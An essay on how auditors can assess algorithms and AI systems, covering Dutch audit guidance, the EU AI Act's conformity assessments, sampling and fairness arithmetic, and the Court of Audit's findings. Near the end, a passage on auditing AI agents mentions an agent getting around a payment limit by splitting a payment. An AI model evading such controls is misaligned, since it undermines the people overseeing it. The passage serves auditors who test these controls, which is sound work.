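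An auditor could easily check whether such a human decision takes place, but it is harder to say when it is good enough. In a KPMG webinar that Computable covered, van Praat and his colleague Mourad Fakirou discussed the bank ING, which used an algorithm to flag suspicious transactions for its compliance staff. ING adjusted the threshold to keep the staff from being overwhelmed, and many potentially fraudulent transactions slipped through. KPMG thought the bank should have hired more people to check the results. ING would have met a criterion that only required a human to review flagged transactions. A useful criterion would also have to cover how many suspicious transactions never reach a human and how much time the staff have for each one they review.

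The NBA's task force wrote that its guide is not an exhaustive checklist and that accountants should not expect it to make them expert enough to give an opinion on an organisation's control of AI. It advised them to bring in specialists for the algorithms themselves. For a more technical framework, it referred them to NOREA's *Guiding Principles Trustworthy AI Investigations*, which it also used as a source. The NBA guide also recommends a review by an independent expert who belongs to a professional body such as NOREA. The accountants' association thus leaves much of the technical work to IT auditors, which fits Vaassen's doubts about whether it is a job for accountants.

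Public bodies have their own auditors and, increasingly, their own criteria. In 2020, the supreme audit institutions of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which audit their governments, published *Auditing AI Systems*, a manual for state auditors who know some statistics but are not AI specialists. They revised it in December 2025.

The new document most relevant to Klous's original case is probably a 2026 guideline from NEN, the Dutch standards body. TNO, a Dutch research institute that helped develop it, explains in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) that the guideline is meant to help public organisations judge whether an algorithm that profiles citizens is fair. Software that selects tax returns for inspection is an obvious candidate for this kind of assessment. The guideline appeared nine years after Klous wrote that testing against society's values needed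 more work, and it covers one type of algorithm in one sector. If that is the normal pace, auditors will lack agreed criteria for many kinds of system for a long time.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets compulsory requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets these requirements. In some cases the assessment must involve a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

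Article 43 of the Act sets out who performs the assessment:

- Providers assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act themselves. These include credit scoring, recruitment, exam grading and decisions about public benefits.
- Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may assess them internally only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.
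- AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that same procedure.

In an internal assessment, the provider checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and whether it developed the AI system as documented. SmartLoan built its credit model for its own use, so it would be both provider and user and would assess itself.

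Among Klous's own examples, the software that supports a doctor's diagnosis would often need an outside assessor because it usually counts as a medical device, but the recruiter's algorithm would not need one. Software that a tax authority uses to select returns for an ordinary inspection may not count as high-risk, since the Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law enforcement category. Facebook's news feed is not on the high-risk list, but a different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their obligations, which is much closer to what Klous proposed.

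Even where the AI Act requires an outside assessor, that assessor doesn't have to be an accounting firm. The notified bodies that assess products are typically testing and certification companies, which have checked medical devices and machinery for decades.

The missing criteria are a problem here too. In *Bottom-up algoritmes toetsen* (2023), Voogt, a co-founder of the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, pointed out that the draft Act demanded representative data, fairness and explainability without making clear what these meant concretely. Mona de Boer, who had earlier argued for a test framework as a condition for accountants' involvement, similarly concluded in her doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy AI and accountability* (2023), that the draft required an assessment before a system went on the market and monitoring afterwards, but gave providers hardly any guidance on how to do either. She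 compared the draft's approach with the methods that algorithm auditors had developed in practice, and made 17 recommendations for closing the gap.

European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, but the standard for conformity assessments was still awaited in 2025, according to the Compact article. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and those for products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were not ready. The postponement would give a lender more time to assess its credit model but would not require an outside assessor.

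The AI Act will create work for firms such as KPMG. Providers may want help interpreting its vague requirements, and some will pay for an independent opinion to reassure customers or regulators. But for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and most of the decisions that worried Klous, the Act does not require the independent check he proposed. Organisations must instead assess their own high-risk systems and enter many of them in a European database.

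## What an auditor can establish about a machine-learning system

In 2018 van Praat and Klous wrote that nobody should expect auditors to understand the logic inside an algorithm, especially one that learns. In their view, auditors would not judge that logic and only need to understand how an organisation can monitor and control the way it develops and uses the algorithm. They compared this to household appliances, where people can see the need for a circuit breaker without understanding the circuits.

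The comparison with a circuit breaker holds for some failures. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current exceeds a limit, whatever the appliance. A lender could similarly suspend a model that rejects twice as many applicants as usual, and an auditor could test that safeguard without knowing anything about the model. But the safeguard would not catch a model that has always rejected too many creditworthy women, because those rejections are already part of its usual rate. Someone would have to examine the model's decisions or the data behind them to find that fault.

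Two years later van Praat helped write the NBA's paper on auditing algorithms, which called for a more demanding audit. According to the paper, the conventional approach is insufficient for learning systems because a largely automatic process produces their rules. The auditor must also examine whether the data suited the purpose, why the developers chose this kind of model, and how they tested and adjusted the result. These questions are better, but an auditor could ask all of them without running the model.

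KPMG in the Netherlands now advertises audits that "go beyond a process-oriented test" and provide insights into an algorithm's inner workings, which the 2018 article said auditors would not examine. The firm was right to change its approach. The part of the circuit-breaker argument that still holds is that an auditor has to test a model's output but doesn't have to follow every calculation inside it.

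### The steps of an audit

According to Compact's 2025 article on opaque models, an AI audit has the same basic structure as any other IT audit. Its example of a fictional lender, SmartLoan, can illustrate what changes at each step.

The auditor first sets the scope. SmartLoan's model only produces a risk score. The final decision also depends on the thresholds for approval and rejection, on data that SmartLoan buys to verify what applicants enter, and on the employees who review applications that score between the two thresholds. An auditor who looked only at the model could miss a reviewer who turns down everyone with a foreign surname. The scope must also specify which version of the model the audit opinion covers.

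The auditor also settles the criteria at this stage. Accuracy measures can mislead. Developers of fraud-detection software, for example, often use a score that treats a missed fraudster and a wrongly suspected citizen as equally bad, although the agency using the software may consider one mistake much worse than the other.

The auditor then does a risk analysis, asking what could keep the system from meeting those criteria and what would make that likely. For example, if nearly all of SmartLoan's past customers were salaried employees, its scores for self-employed people may be unreliable.

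Testing the controls is familiar work for an auditor, who reads the documentation, checks who can change the model, and looks at whether SmartLoan keeps its error logs up to date and follows its own fairness policy. The auditor then tests the model itself and issues an opinion.

Compact recommends that the report distinguish between tests that support reasonable assurance, such as checks of individual decisions, and those that support only limited assurance, such as reviews of controls. This seems mistaken, because the level of assurance depends on the amount and quality of the evidence, while the kind of test determines what the opinion is about. ISAE 3402 statements give reasonable assurance about controls, and an auditor who checked only a few decisions would have weak evidence about results.

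### Methods for opaque models

KPMG's *6 key challenges of auditing AI* (2025), from the firm's Singapore office, begins with opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its decisions. Compact's answer is to combine tests of the controls with tests of the model's behaviour, most of which don't require anyone to understand its inner workings:

- **Substantive testing.** The auditor examines a set of decisions, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women.
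- **Reperformance.** The auditor runs old applications through the model again and checks that the scores are the same. This can reveal an unauthorised change, but a consistently unfair model passes.
- **Independent testing.** The auditor feeds the model new cases, some of them designed to trip it up. Two applications that differ only in postcode would show whether postcode affects the score.
- **Replication.** The auditor builds a reference model and looks at where the two disagree. A disagreement doesn't prove an error, but it shows where to look.

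Compact also suggests that auditors calculate some of SmartLoan's decisions by hand, using the same business rules and thresholds. That works for the rules around the model, such as the score needed for automatic approval. But auditors can't calculate the score itself by hand unless the model is very simple.

Techniques such as LIME and SHAP can show an auditor that an applicant's postcode lowered their score, but not that living in that postcode makes anyone less likely to repay. In *Slimme Symbiose*, his inaugural lecture at Tilburg University, Renkema (2025) argues that a model can predict accurately from correlations without capturing why something happens, and that its results can then look more reliable than they are. Renkema, who is also a chief auditor at Rabobank, thinks auditors should be able to judge whether the logic behind high-risk systems is valid, which is a much higher standard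 than the one van Praat and Klous set in 2018.

Some explanations are easier to check. SmartLoan tells rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, such as an extra €500 of monthly income. An auditor can add €500 to the monthly income in a copy of the application and run it again. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was false.

### What a clean sample leaves open

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor draws 300 of a benefits agency's decisions at random, has experienced officials redo each one, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 decisions would be about 5 percent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

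If the error rate could be as high as 1 percent and the agency makes a million decisions a year, it could get up to 10,000 of them wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to find no errors in about 3,000 decisions, and officials would have to redo all 3,000.

The errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 1 percent of applicants have income from abroad and the system gets all of their cases wrong, there is again a 5 percent chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them. An auditor who anticipates this risk can draw extra cases from the group, which is a good reason to do the risk analysis first.

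Samples can be much smaller in practice. To check SmartLoan's encryption and masking of personal data, Compact proposes examining roughly five to ten operations. If ten operations showed no faults, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the fault rate would still be about 26 percent. A sample this small is defensible if the same software handles every operation in the same way, but it would be far too small for checking lending decisions.

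The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise an error. Officials can check a benefit decision against the law, but it may take 30 years to find out whether a borrower repays a mortgage. And the 1 percent limit holds only as long as new cases resemble those in the sample.

### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

In a second invented example, about fairness, an agency uses a model to flag benefit applications for fraud investigation. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, of which 200 in group A and 100 in group B are fraudulent. In both groups the model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent applications (its recall), and 80 percent of the applications it flags are fraudulent (its precision).

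| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| All flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Honest but flagged | 40 | 20 |
| All honest applications | 800 | 900 |
| Share of honest applications flagged (false positive rate) | 5% | 2.2% |

The agency can correctly say that it treats the groups equally, since four out of five flags are right in both. An honest applicant in group A can reply, also correctly, that she is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant in group B.

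A better audit would not remove the conflict, which follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of applications that are fraudulent, then

*false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall*

When the fraud rate *p* differs between groups, a model with the same precision and recall for each group will have different false positive rates, unless it never flags an honest applicant or never catches a fraudulent one. The agency could flag fewer people in group A, but it would probably miss more fraud there.

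An auditor can report all these figures but has no professional basis for deciding which kind of equality matters. The model passes if the criteria require equal precision, but fails if they allow false positive rates to differ by no more than two percentage points.

The numbers of fraudulent applications may be unreliable. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) gives an example in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Suppose an agency used to pursue cohabitation fraud more intensively than other kinds, and most of the people who committed it were women. A model trained on the agency's records would select women for checks more often, and the extra checks would uncover more violations among women. An auditor who assumed the records were correct would find the model accurate.

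### The Court of Audit's findings

The Court, which audits central government, has tried to audit real systems. For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it asked ministries to list the algorithms that made predictions or recommendations and substantially affected citizens, businesses or the government's own conduct. About a third of these made decisions automatically. No more than a tenth were technically sophisticated, and the Court found none that were fully self-learning. It was able to examine and assess all the algorithms it identified, and so concluded that algorithms were not a black box to an independent auditor.

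This supports Klous's view that outsiders can audit algorithms, but mostly for simple software such as decision trees. The Court also tested three of the algorithms in depth. Outside organisations managed two of them, and the officials responsible could not prove that the IT controls worked. In one case nobody had kept the data, for privacy reasons, so the Court could not establish whether the algorithm met ethical principles such as fairness.

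In 2022 the Court tested nine algorithms, and three met its requirements:

- **Met the requirements:** the systems that assess medical fitness to drive, match traffic fines to vehicle owners' addresses, and alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments.
- **Fell short mainly on IT controls:** the systems for housing benefit, state pensions and coronavirus support for businesses.
- **Fell short on several points:** the police's crime prediction system, a search tool for immigration records and software that checks passport photos.

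The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. The only two complex systems, one for crime prediction and one for passport photos, both failed. Two systems are too few to show that complexity caused the failures. The Court also warned against generalising from its results, because it had deliberately picked algorithms it thought likely to have problems.

The Court passed an algorithm if the organisation had taken measures against all the main risks, so it was largely judging controls. It found that the police did not check their system for bias, but this does not show that the system was biased. Most of the organisations did not check for bias either, and the Court wrote that it could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged particular groups. Finding out would have required testing the algorithms' results.

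The audit was still useful. According to the Court's English summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Several also took the absence of error messages as proof that everything worked. An auditor can find such weaknesses without knowing anything about machine learning. The junior minister responsible for digitalisation took immediate action, but the Court found the response of the police and the migration service worrying.

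### Models from outside suppliers

The passport photo software was opaque because the government agency that used it had outsourced its development and management under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency therefore could not check whether the software still did its job.

A model's contract, as well as its mathematics, can thus make it a black box, and the contract is easier to change. The agency could have reserved the right to test the model with its own photos. An auditor could then have compared rejection rates for people of different ages and skin colours without seeing any source code.

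Large suppliers may refuse such terms. Renkema points out that a few technology companies control both the computing capacity and the models that others depend on. Customers often have to make do with the supplier's security certificates, which don't show whether a model works equally well for everyone. The NBA's paper suggested having a trusted third party examine an algorithm that one company supplies to many others, much as ISAE 3402 statements spare each customer a separate audit. A temp agency that bought a recruitment model would still have to test it on its own vacancies and applicants.

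*Auditing artificial intelligence* (2025), from KPMG's American branch, also proposes reviewing how a company manages AI that suppliers add to products it already uses. This is sensible, because a company may not know that a software update has added a model. According to Compact, an auditor who cannot see the training data or the model should say so in the report. If the missing evidence is essential to the opinion, the auditor should also narrow the opinion or withhold it.

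### Change after the opinion

An audit opinion on a lending model can go out of date quickly, whereas audited accounts for 2025 still describe 2025 a year later. If SmartLoan retrains its model every month, an opinion from January no longer covers the model in use in February. A supplier may also replace a model without telling its customers. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as conditions change, which specialists call drift. This can happen, for instance, if interest rates rise and more borrowers fall behind on their payments.

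Compact therefore advises auditors to state only whether a system met the criteria when they assessed it, and not to imply certainty about the future. This is honest, but the opinion is of little use to a customer who applies for a loan in November if SmartLoan replaced the audited model in February.

Controls are the best way to keep an audit result useful after a model is retrained, and they are the strongest part of van Praat and Klous's approach. Suppose an auditor has tested one version of the model for unequal rejection rates and has established that SmartLoan repeats the test before every release and blocks any version that fails. The finding then has some value for later versions, whereas without the control it would apply only until the next retraining. The auditor still needs to test the model to know whether SmartLoan's own test detects anything.

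Internal auditors are in the organization all year, so they can help between external audits. In a 2026 paper, KPMG in the Netherlands urges them to extend their work to processes that run on AI, and to do so in good time.

### General-purpose models and agents

These methods suit a system with one task. *The AI Act Road to Compliance* (2025), a guide for auditors, describes a general-purpose model as one trained on a large amount of data and able to perform a wide range of tasks, so that many other systems can build on it. Such a model might draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. An auditor cannot draw a random sample of its work, because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

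Auditors usually assess a general-purpose model in one particular application. If a bank uses the model only to sort customers' emails, the auditor can take a sample of emails and check whether the model sorted them correctly. The result covers only that use, so the bank needs a new audit if it later lets the model answer the emails. The auditor would also need a different definition of an error, since a reply can be mostly right and still contain an invented fee.

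An AI agent is harder to audit because it chooses its own steps. KPMG's *AI Assurance*, which describes the firm's service, contrasts a simple classification model that supports decisions with a complex language-model system that takes them autonomously, and suggests defining the scope accordingly. The auditor of an agent has to test whole tasks as well as single steps. For example, if an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a task takes 50 steps, only about 60 percent of tasks will be free of errors (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61), assuming the errors are independent. Whole-task tests also show how an agent handles its mistakes, since some agents notice and correct them while others build on them.

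No set of test tasks will cover everything an agent might do, so the limits placed on it matter more. An auditor can check which data the agent can read, which actions need a person's approval and whether it leaves a complete log. The circuit breaker analogy fits an agent much better than it fits the lending model. A payment limit of €1,000 works whatever the agent's reasoning, provided the agent cannot get around it, for example by splitting a payment in two. The auditor should therefore try to break the limit as well as read its description. Such limits contain the damage an agent can do, but they do not show that it does its work well.

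### Who can do the work

Most of these tests require statistics and programming, so the doubts that Pieter de Kok and Pheijffer raised about accountants' skills, as reported in Accountant, apply here too. In its 2020 paper, the NBA largely agreed, saying that training did not focus enough on these skills and that only a fairly small group of specialists had them. Peter Eimers, a professor of auditing who also worked at PwC, was more optimistic at a 2019 seminar on IT in accountancy training. He said that courses had improved and that they prepare beginners who go on learning throughout their careers.

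Training has since begun to change. Renkema leads a specialisation in data and AI within the IT audit programme at the business school TIAS. That helps future IT auditors, but it doesn't answer Pheijffer's question about how accountants are trained.

No single auditor needs all the skills. KPMG says that it combines data science, auditing, IT, law and ethics in one team. The list of contributors to the textbook *Advanced Digital Auditing* (Berghout, Fijneman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such teams exist. Those from the Court of Audit include a specialist in statistics and data science and a director who is both a certified accountant and an IT auditor. Alexander Boer, a contributor from KPMG, spent two decades as an AI researcher and lecturer at the University of Amsterdam.

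Compact still treats it as an open question whether IT auditors can do this work alone. For a decision tree they probably can, and for an opaque lending model they should bring in a data scientist. But whoever signs the opinion must know enough to challenge the specialists. If the data scientist reports a precision of 80 percent, the signatory should ask whether that figure is the same for every group and how anyone knows which flagged cases were really fraud.
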